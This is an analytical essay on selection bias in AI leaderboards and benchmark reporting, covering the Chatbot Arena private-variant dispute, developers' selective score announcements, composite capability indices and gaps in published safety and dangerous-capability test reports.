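The identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, and each score lies inside the other's stated interval. The interval around 1052 reaches at least 1073, and the one around 1069 goes down to 1050 or lower. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points for each score and about 15 for the gap between them. Identical models would then differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

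This doesn't refute the argument, since the bias consists of such chance differences. A developer who always published the higher of two scores this noisy would gain about 6 points on average. But a single pair can't measure that average, and the result is no more than ordinary noise would produce. It shows how tightly packed the leaderboard was, with four other models inside a 17-point gap.

The gap between the different variants is stronger evidence of a real difference. It is about 2.2 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur about 3% of the time if the two were equally strong. However, the paper describes the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those the variants obtained. If the team chose the widest gap from several scores, the evidence is weaker than the 3% figure implies.

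### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised some changes but disputed most of the findings. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had always published scores only for publicly available models. An earlier version of the rules, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, did let developers test unreleased models anonymously. But LMArena also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants, so the earlier rules had probably not made this clear.

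Chatbot Arena's operators also denied favouring large developers. They said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more models. By the operators' count, Cohere had tested two to three times as many unreleased models as OpenAI or xAI.

The operators objected mainly to the size of the effect. The original paper had claimed a gain of 100 points or more, based on a simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that the operators published with their reply, says that this simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve whose spread the researchers had chosen. A revised version of the paper simulates battles and puts the gain at about 50 points from 20 variants, though a summary box in the same version still gives about 100 points from 10. Using $m_N$, the 50-point gain requires a standard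 deviation of about 27 points between variants, while the 100-point gain requires about 65. The paper doesn't measure the actual spread among any developer's private variants, so neither figure estimates what Meta or Google gained.

The operators ran their own simulation with identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For the same case, the formula above gives 14 points and an appendix to the paper by Singh and colleagues gives 18, so the two sides nearly agree about identical variants.

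The operators added that new votes soon remove the bias, because the luck that helped a variant win in private testing doesn't carry over to them. This is correct, but how soon depends on whether the published score still counts the old votes. If it does, a 13-point bias from 3,000 private votes falls to about 6 points after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. If the operators discard the old votes, the bias disappears at once. A model also gets new votes only while it keeps appearing in battles, and Singh's team found that 205 of the 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing by spring 2025. Any remaining bias in those models' scores would stay there.

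The operators pointed out that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, and complained that the paper had first reported the scores without intervals. They also disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for the share of open models. Their own figure of 40.9% includes models whose weights are public but which lack a full open-source licence. The paper counts those models separately, and adding its shares for the two groups gives 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about definitions.

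### Lucky variants and better ones

Real variants are seldom equally strong. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the published score exceeds the average variant's true score by $m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ on average. This lead divides into two parts:

$$\underbrace{m_N\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{a better variant}}+\underbrace{m_N\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

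The table shows both parts for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Spread of true scores ($\tau$) | Total lead | Better variant | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The more the variants differ, the larger the developer's advantage and the smaller the error in the published score. Much of the dispute is about how much of that advantage counts as bias. Singh et al. count all of it, and note that it persists however many votes are collected. The operators count only the part due to luck, and argue that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

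The operators are mostly right that the score is accurate for the released model. If a developer releases a variant that voters really do prefer, its high score isn't a mistake. Singh's team have a better case on comparisons between developers. Someone who reads the leaderboard to see which company builds stronger models is comparing the best of 27 attempts with what may be another company's only attempt. In one of the team's simulations, a developer with the weaker set of models overtakes a stronger rival this way.

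A variant that wins on Arena isn't necessarily better at other tasks. Singh's team trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a standard test of general knowledge went from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so a gain there might not appear in human votes. The experiment also tested the effect of training, not of choosing among finished variants, but it does show that a developer can improve on Arena-style prompts without improving more generally.

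### The Llama 4 model that Meta did not release

The operators' defence assumes that people can use the model whose score was published. That assumption failed in April 2025. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one developer tested 27 private variants before listing a model that took second place. That model was evidently Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

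Meta listed one version of Maverick on Chatbot Arena and offered a different one for download. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clear that the listed model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the listed model's battles for inspection and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it did significantly worse, according to the news site The Decoder.

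More votes could not have corrected this error, because they would have made the customised model's score more precise, but readers took that score to describe the downloadable model. The mismatch between the two models matters more here than the private variants, since it would have misled readers even if Meta had tested only one model.

### Other leaderboards

A leaderboard can overstate its leader even if every developer submits only one model, because the top entry probably owes part of its score to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, reranked the 173 models each time, and calculated how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling this excess to the full benchmark, they estimated that the leaders' score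 of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

That method uses only public scores. For private variants, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden attempts it would take for a published lead to no longer be statistically significant. The answer depends on how closely the variants' scores are correlated. Near-copies tend to miss the same benchmark questions, so they offer fewer independent chances of a lucky score. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, different users judge each variant on different prompts, so the errors are probably closer to independent, and the correction would be closer to the one for 27 independent variants.

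Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 gaps between neighbouring entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed benchmarks. Only three were significant, even before adjusting for hidden variants. The leading model's advantage would survive 27 hidden variants only if the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69 (0.85 after stricter adjustments), which nobody outside the company can check.

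### Rule changes since the dispute

In their reply, the operators promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The policy that LMArena (2025) published that September applies a "preliminary" label to any model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. The label stays until the model has received "enough" new votes, but the policy does not give a number.

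The September policy also lists retired models, as Singh's team had recommended. The policy does not adopt the team's two main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants each developer could test, perhaps to three at a time. Instead, it lets all developers test several variants, subject to the site's capacity. The operators send the results privately to the developer and then remove the variant from the site. A developer can also withdraw a variant before its score has stabilised.

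Arena's terms, last updated on 30 April 2026 (Arena, 2026), cover models that receive a public score before their release. The developer must announce that the model will be available to the public within two weeks of the score, and must give Arena access to it for at least 30 days. The score is preliminary until the official release. If the developer ends access early, Arena removes the model until Arena can evaluate it again. These terms make it harder to advertise a score for a model that never comes out, but readers can't learn from them how many other variants the developer tried.

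Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for that number and for a record showing that they chose the set of variants before seeing any results. Most benchmark operators would have to trust the developer's answer, but Arena's operators already have the number and the scores because the private tests run on their site. Like the FDA with antidepressant trials, they have the records needed to calculate how far the published results differ from the full set.

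## Benchmark scores that developers choose to announce

Unlike Arena, most benchmarks have no outside operator who sees the private scores. The developer runs the tasks itself and decides which scores to announce, and outsiders can't tell how many it withheld.

### What eleven developers announced in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appear in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The figures imply that only about 17 were used by six or more developers.

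The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. It appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, so two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing two new models from their announcements will often find few scores in common.

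Benchmarks that share a name may be different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified are different programming tests, and that scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable.

Baack's percentages show that the choice of benchmarks varies a great deal, but not whether developers withheld bad scores. If developers picked benchmarks at random, their choices would also overlap very little, but the average would not be biased. Conversely, all 11 developers could announce the same ten benchmarks and omit an eleventh on which they had all done badly, and the dataset would show perfect agreement in their choice of benchmarks.

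The variety also has innocent explanations. The 231 benchmarks cover programming, mathematics, images and the use of software tools, among other things, and a model that can't process images has no score to report on an image benchmark. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of the model releases. Baack's team read only press releases and company blogs, so a score missing from an announcement may be in the model's system card.

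Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress. LiveCodeBench, for example, is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or, in one developer's case, of "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers also announced their models' scores on 36 benchmarks they had helped create. These findings make it plausible that results influence the choice of benchmarks, but they don't show what the unannounced scores were or whether any exist.

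The Indian models Param2 and Krutrim-2 have no published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions that many developers use. The Indian assessment concludes that the public record can't show whether the developers skipped the test or ran it and withheld the scores.

### Checking the announced scores

Outsiders can at least check whether the scores that developers announce are accurate. The research organisation Epoch AI compared GPQA Diamond scores for one leading model from each of eight developers with the results of its own runs. Seven of the scores came from the developers. Mistral had not reported a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

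| Model | Announced score (%) | Epoch's run (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error of Epoch's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

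No gap was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But seven separate tests could each miss a small exaggeration that all the developers share, so it is worth pooling them. The gaps average +1.1 points. Dividing each gap by its standard error gives a z-value, and the seven z-values combine into one:

$$Z=\frac{z_1+\dots+z_7}{\sqrt{7}}=\frac{3.03}{2.65}=1.14$$

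Chance alone would produce a combined value at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. Six of the seven gaps are positive, but a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would also occur by chance one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points, so the data are consistent with no exaggeration and also with an exaggeration of 2 or 3 points.

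The standard errors are only approximately right for judging the gap between announced scores and Epoch's. They leave out the chance error in the developers' own runs, which makes them too small. They also seem to allow for luck in which questions the benchmark contains, which makes them too large, because both sides asked the same questions and most of that luck cancels out of the gap. If they are too large overall, the tendency towards higher announced scores may not be due to chance. It could still come from different prompts or settings, and a 1-point difference matters little among models whose scores in Epoch's runs range from 67% to 87%.

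Epoch tested only one benchmark, a widely used one on which outsiders would soon notice an inflated score. The more serious limit is that it could compare only scores that someone had announced. If a developer ran ten benchmarks and accurately announced only its best six scores, a check like Epoch's would show no gap. Similarly, checking only the antidepressant articles that agreed with the FDA would have revealed nothing about the unpublished trials.

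Accurate scores can mislead if they come from different models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could then be correct even though no single model had produced them all.

### How selection enters a composite index

A composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them, a careful index compares each result with the score expected from the model's general ability and the benchmark's difficulty. In the following example, a model does better than expected on two benchmarks, worse on two, and exactly as expected on one. Its developer announces the best three results.

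| Benchmark | Expected score | Actual score | Difference | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 86 | +6 | Yes |
| B | 65 | 68 | +3 | Yes |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 40 | 37 | −3 | No |
| E | 30 | 24 | −6 | No |
| Average of all five | 53 | 53 | 0 | |
| Average of the announced three | 65 | 68 | +3 | |

The announced scores average 68, which is 15 points above the true average of 53. Twelve of those points arise because the announced benchmarks are easier, with an average expected score of 65. An index that adjusts for difficulty removes those 12 points but not the other 3, which arise because the model beat expectations on the benchmarks its developer announced. An analyst who sees only those scores will still overestimate the model after the adjustment.

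Differences like these do occur, because developers aim for different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) predicted each model's scores from its general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and one did worse on SWE-bench Verified.

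If all developers are equally selective about the scores they announce, the error partly cancels out in the rankings. Every benchmark's public scores would be too high, so the index would underestimate the benchmarks' difficulty and lower every model's rating to compensate. A developer that announced all its scores would rank too low, because its ratings would also be lowered even though its scores weren't inflated. Selective developers would have the same advantage over it that a drug company had in the antidepressant rankings if it reported selectively while its competitors did not.

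### Where two indices get their scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method that Ho and colleagues describe. It assumes that a model $m$ with capability $C_m$ scores

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

on benchmark $b$, where $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ measures how steeply scores rise with capability. This is the same curve as Arena's formula for win rates, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model near the middle of the curve would gain about 0.12 units of capability from the 3-point error in the example. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so this is worth between two and three months of progress.

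Ho's team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible total. The method estimates each model's capability from the available scores without filling in the missing ones. This works if the missing scores would have been neither better nor worse than the fitted curve predicts. In statistical terms, the method assumes that scores are missing at random once capability and difficulty are taken into account.

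Ho and colleagues checked how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks by dropping some at random, 100 times. The median estimate of progress hardly changed, at 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. The check doesn't protect against selective announcements, because scores removed at random are on average no worse than those that remain.

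Epoch's better protection is to obtain scores that developers do not control. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's list. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for another 32 from external leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for only the remaining 14. Epoch acknowledges that developers' scores might be cherry-picked, and says the other two sources reduce the problem because they report results regardless of outcome. That is true of Epoch's own runs, but less certain for an external leaderboard if developers decide whether to enter a model, or can test it privately first as they did on Chatbot Arena.

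Most of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks are old ones, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, which Epoch added to cover a wider range of difficulty. Any cherry-picking of these scores would mainly affect older models. If it made those models look better than they were, the index would understate how much models have improved since.

Two of Epoch's other rules also affect selection bias. The first reduces it by dropping any model with fewer than four scores, so the model in the example would be left out if only its best three scores were available. With its best four, the error would fall from 3 points to 1.5. If Epoch ran both of the omitted benchmarks itself, the error would disappear. The second rule can increase the bias. When a model has been tested in several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, Epoch takes the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what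 the model can do. Part of that score may be luck, as with the best of several variants on Arena.

A second index uses no scores reported by developers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, from November 2026, as a weighted average of nine evaluations. The company runs all nine itself on every model, with the same prompts and scoring rules, so a developer can't improve its position by leaving out a bad score.

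The company's index still has gaps. Staff review any question that a model's online service fails to answer after 30 attempts, and they don't publish results affected by persistent failures. If every available service for a model refuses a question, the model may lose marks, although the company says the effect is not material. The index also can't include a model if its developer doesn't let the company use it.

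Artificial Analysis also decides which benchmarks to include in its index, and it changes them often. By September 2026 it had dropped AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the three most popular benchmarks in Baack's data for 2025. Such changes can favour one developer's strengths over another's, but they apply to every model, so they do not let a developer pick its own best results. The kind of selection in the five-benchmark example therefore does not occur among models that have completed the index's tests. It can occur in Epoch's index, though mainly with older benchmarks, and nothing prevents it in a table of announced scores.

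### Testing the omitted scores directly

To test whether developers leave out their worse scores, a researcher could group scores measured by an outside organisation according to whether the developer had announced a result on that benchmark. If developers choose which results to announce based on the scores, the outside scores should be lower on the benchmarks they left out.

Raw scores would give the wrong answer, because a developer might omit a benchmark that is hard for everyone, or one so easy that every model gets nearly full marks. The researcher should instead compare each score's difference from expectation, model by model:

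$$d=\text{average difference (announced)}-\text{average difference (omitted)}$$

In the five-benchmark example, the announced scores are 3 points above expectation and the omitted ones 4.5 points below, so $d$ is 7.5. Multiplying $d$ by the missing share, two fifths, gives the 3-point error in the average. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researcher would shuffle the labels "announced" and "omitted" within each model many times and recalculate $d$ each time.

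No published study appears to have done this, although much of the data is public. Benchmarking-Cultures-25 lists what 11 developers announced in 2025, and Epoch's database has independent scores for many of the same models. A researcher would have to add scores from system cards and exclude benchmarks that appeared after a model's release or that need abilities the model lacks. The expected scores should come only from independent results, because selective announcements would otherwise distort the standard used to detect them.

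In Ho's data, predictions of unseen scores were typically wrong by about 10 points. With errors of that size, an 80% chance of detecting a $d$ of 3 points would require about 175 announced and 175 omitted scores. For a $d$ of 7.5 points, 28 of each would be enough. These are minimums, because scores from one developer all reflect the same release policy and so are not independent.

The closest test is in an appendix to Ho and colleagues' paper. They labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. They took nine such benchmarks and ten others, all from 2024 or later, and estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. Estimated capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher in the first group, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. Differences of that size were common when the team split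 the benchmarks at random, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark anchored the scale. The team concluded that the results were not statistically significant evidence of developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically. Two of the five authors work at Google DeepMind, which paid for the research.

This is weak evidence that selective reporting is rare, because the labels apply to benchmarks rather than to models. If OpenAI announced a good score on a benchmark and Meta left out a bad one, the benchmark would count as reported for both. The test also combines the problem of withholding scores, which changes only what the public sees, with the problem of training models to do well on a benchmark, which raises the scores themselves.

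The method could also miss score inflation that all models share. If every model scored 5 points too high on the reported benchmarks, the fit could treat those benchmarks as easier and leave the estimated capabilities almost unchanged. The test is better at detecting inflation that differs between models, but those differences may largely cancel out in the average.

Ho's data also include an omission that simple cherry-picking doesn't explain. None of the eight developers had reported a GeoBench score, although Google's Gemini models did better on it than predicted. Google may never have run the test, or may not have considered it important.

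*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tested for selective reporting of computing costs in a sample of 1,122 cases in which AI replaced an earlier scientific method. It found no significant evidence that authors were more likely to report these costs when the AI performed better (p = 0.814). However, the test could not show whether authors withheld high costs, because the unreported costs were unknown. Independent benchmark scores would avoid this problem by supplying the results that developers did not announce.

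In a sample of 500 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found a weak positive correlation between how complete a model's documentation was and how well the model performed, though many well-documented models did poorly and some with little documentation did well. If published scores follow the same pattern, an average of them would be slightly too high. However, the paper examined documentation in general rather than the omission of particular scores.

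Even a clear result from the direct test would not establish the developers' motives. A developer may train a model for the benchmarks it has already decided to announce. The model would then do worse on the omitted ones, even if the developer had never run them. An average of announced scores would have the same error as if the developer had run the omitted benchmarks and hidden the results.

### Missing settings and missing scores

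Independent scores are scarcer than the number of public leaderboards suggests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 results from leaderboards, papers and developers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only 49,865 of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or 1.4%, had a score. Most of the rest were probably never tested, and many would make no sense to test. For 98.2% of the pairs with scores, the scores came from only one party, so nobody could compare a developer's figure with an outsider's.

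Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Epoch's comparison found less disagreement, but it used the same settings for every model and covered a single well-known benchmark. Reuel's threshold also makes no allowance for chance, which can easily produce a 5-point difference on a short test.

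Different settings can produce very different scores without any dishonesty. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores from nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting MMLU scores for the same Llama model and eventually traced the conflict to the software that ran the benchmark and graded the answers.

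Readers can rarely investigate a reported score using the published record. Reuel's team checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat it, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of results. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both a developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

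A developer that doesn't publish its test settings can still report results selectively, even if it announces every benchmark it ran. It could try several prompts or answer limits and report the best result, much as medical researchers can try several analyses. Missing settings don't show that developers do this, but an outsider who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer chose favourable settings or just different ones.

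The results in Evaluation Cards come largely from Every Eval Ever, a shared database and file format created by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere. It held about 230,000 results when IBM Research described it. Contributors may leave fields blank, which the database can mark as missing. If two reports conflict, both stay visible. Nobody can delete a submitted record or quietly overwrite it, so a developer can't withdraw an embarrassing score once someone has entered it, although it can withdraw one from a private test on Arena.

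A database shows blank fields only for results that someone has submitted. If a developer runs a benchmark and withholds the score, the database has no record of it, and that pairing of model and benchmark looks the same as one that nobody tested. A plan registered before the test would distinguish the two cases. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks in Reuel's data.

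## Published safety tests: which models have them and what they leave out

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of Chinese AI models with public safety results. It reviewed 857 models that nine large developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result that the firm could match to that specific model, and nine (1.1%) had one by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

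### What SemiAnalysis counted

Arab 48's *A disclosure gap in China's AI safety tests* (2026) describes the firm's rules for counting disclosures. A disclosure had to give a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or ways around the model's safeguards. A general statement that the developer had trained or tested the model for safety did not count. A flagship model's result did not count for its other sizes and versions.

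The rule about flagships has a large effect on a developer's rate. Suppose a developer publishes a safety result for its largest model and releases nine smaller versions without results of their own. Its rate is 10% by this method, but 100% if model families are counted instead. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their releases differently.

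The firm also cautioned that a missing result doesn't prove nobody ran a test. DeepSeek says it conducts safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Other organisations test Chinese models too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 with help from an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

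A developer doesn't always decide alone what to publish. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes Z.ai's public list of software flaws its model had found. The list has disappeared from the company's website, which now says future findings will appear in state databases.

The count therefore shows a very large gap in the public record, but it does not show that developers withheld results because the results were bad. Such selection is plausible, and the data put almost no limit on how much bias it could cause. If the developers had tested all 857 models, the formula from the first section would allow a bias of up to 5.2 standard deviations.

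Of the 31 published results, 22 appeared after the model's launch. Such late results are least useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer can't take such a model back.

### American and European developers

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The closest substitute, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers developers from several regions. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and scored each from 0 to 3 in seven areas, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. A report got 0 in an area if it mentioned no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

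The area most like SemiAnalysis's safety tests is "sensitive content", which includes hate speech and violence.

| Developer | Country | Sensitive content | Average of all seven areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Meta | United States | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| Cohere | Canada | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic | United States | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | United States | 1.29 | 0.74 |
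| DeepSeek | China | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | France | 0.45 | 0.32 |

On sensitive content, the two Chinese developers in the table scored about the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mistral scored far lower, so thin reporting is evidently not limited to China. These scores are compatible with SemiAnalysis's 3.6% because Reuel's team favoured more visible models, while SemiAnalysis counted every size and version.

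The social impact study excluded dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the Chinese developers do publish less about those. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) looked for biorisk tests in the documents of eight developers. By June 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each described at least one test and its results. The other four, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not said publicly whether they had run any.

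More than a year later, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety reports for some of their major models. Comparing developers on major models is fairer than using the 3.6%, which includes many minor releases.

Using a looser definition than SemiAnalysis, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a safety evaluation in about 65% of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, but many of the cards covered the subject only superficially. A card that mentions safety testing without giving a result would count toward that 65% but not toward SemiAnalysis's 3.6%.

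### Scores without thresholds or comparisons

Even with a published score, readers may not be able to tell whether a model is dangerous. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed the dangerous-capability tests of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the developers seldom explained why their results, many of which looked strong, showed that a model was safe.

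OpenAI reported four biological tests of its model o3. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI said was close to saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it didn't say what result would mean a model had crossed that threshold. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores for comparison. A reader couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

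A report can also omit the score. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" on three simulated computer networks than an earlier model, which had already broken into two of them.

A threshold doesn't help much if readers can't interpret it. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at five times that. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%. That score may be possible if the scale goes above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the scale.

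McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with advice from 23 experts. It asks developers for information of six kinds:

- what danger the test is relevant to, and what result would show or rule out that danger;
- how many questions it contains, and how the developer graded the answers;
- which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards switched on and what help;
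- the model's average or best score, how uncertain it is and how many times the developer ran the test;
- how humans did, or why a human comparison would not be suitable;
- what the developer concludes, what would have changed its mind and whether it wrote that down in advance.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which were detailed for their time. The number of criteria varies because some don't apply to every test.

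| Model | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported test | 5 of 19 |

At least one of the reports met 16 of the standard's 23 criteria in full or in part. Developers could therefore publish most of the missing kinds of information, at least for some tests.

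Some details could help a person build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give these to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Ho and Berg don't think secrecy about hazards fully explains the omissions, because they found that developers also left out details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores.

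STREAM rates only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a test too weak to find the danger.

### How a weak test hides a capability

A model's score depends on elicitation, meaning how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities. A tester might not give the model the software it needs, or might count an answer as wrong because of its format. A real-world user could fix either problem. The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can recognise it.

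In the following hypothetical example, each developer's test finds only half of what its model can do. The developers consider a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of the tasks.

| Model | Share of tasks it can complete | Score in the developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 25% |

If all four publish their scores, nobody has withheld anything, yet the average is 25 points too low and the two dangerous models both appear safe. The earlier bias formula needs a second term to cover this case:

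$$\text{error}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)}{\overline{R}}+(\overline{S}-\overline{C})$$

where $R$ marks released results as before, $S$ is the measured score and $C$ is what the model can do. The first term is the error from selection and the second is the error from weak testing. If A's developer now withholds its 40%, the released average falls to 20%. Selection accounts for 5 points of the error and weak testing for the other 25.

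Uneven testing can also reverse a ranking. If B's developer tested thoroughly and reported 60%, while A's developer tested less and still reported 40%, B would look more dangerous even though it is the less capable model.

Stein-Perlman gives several examples of weak elicitation. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on some AI research tasks, although METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had previously measured 0.51. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

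Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they can't show how often testing is this weak or how far a typical score falls short. They also don't show that the models were dangerous. He says Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, even though the company's tests could not have ruled them out.

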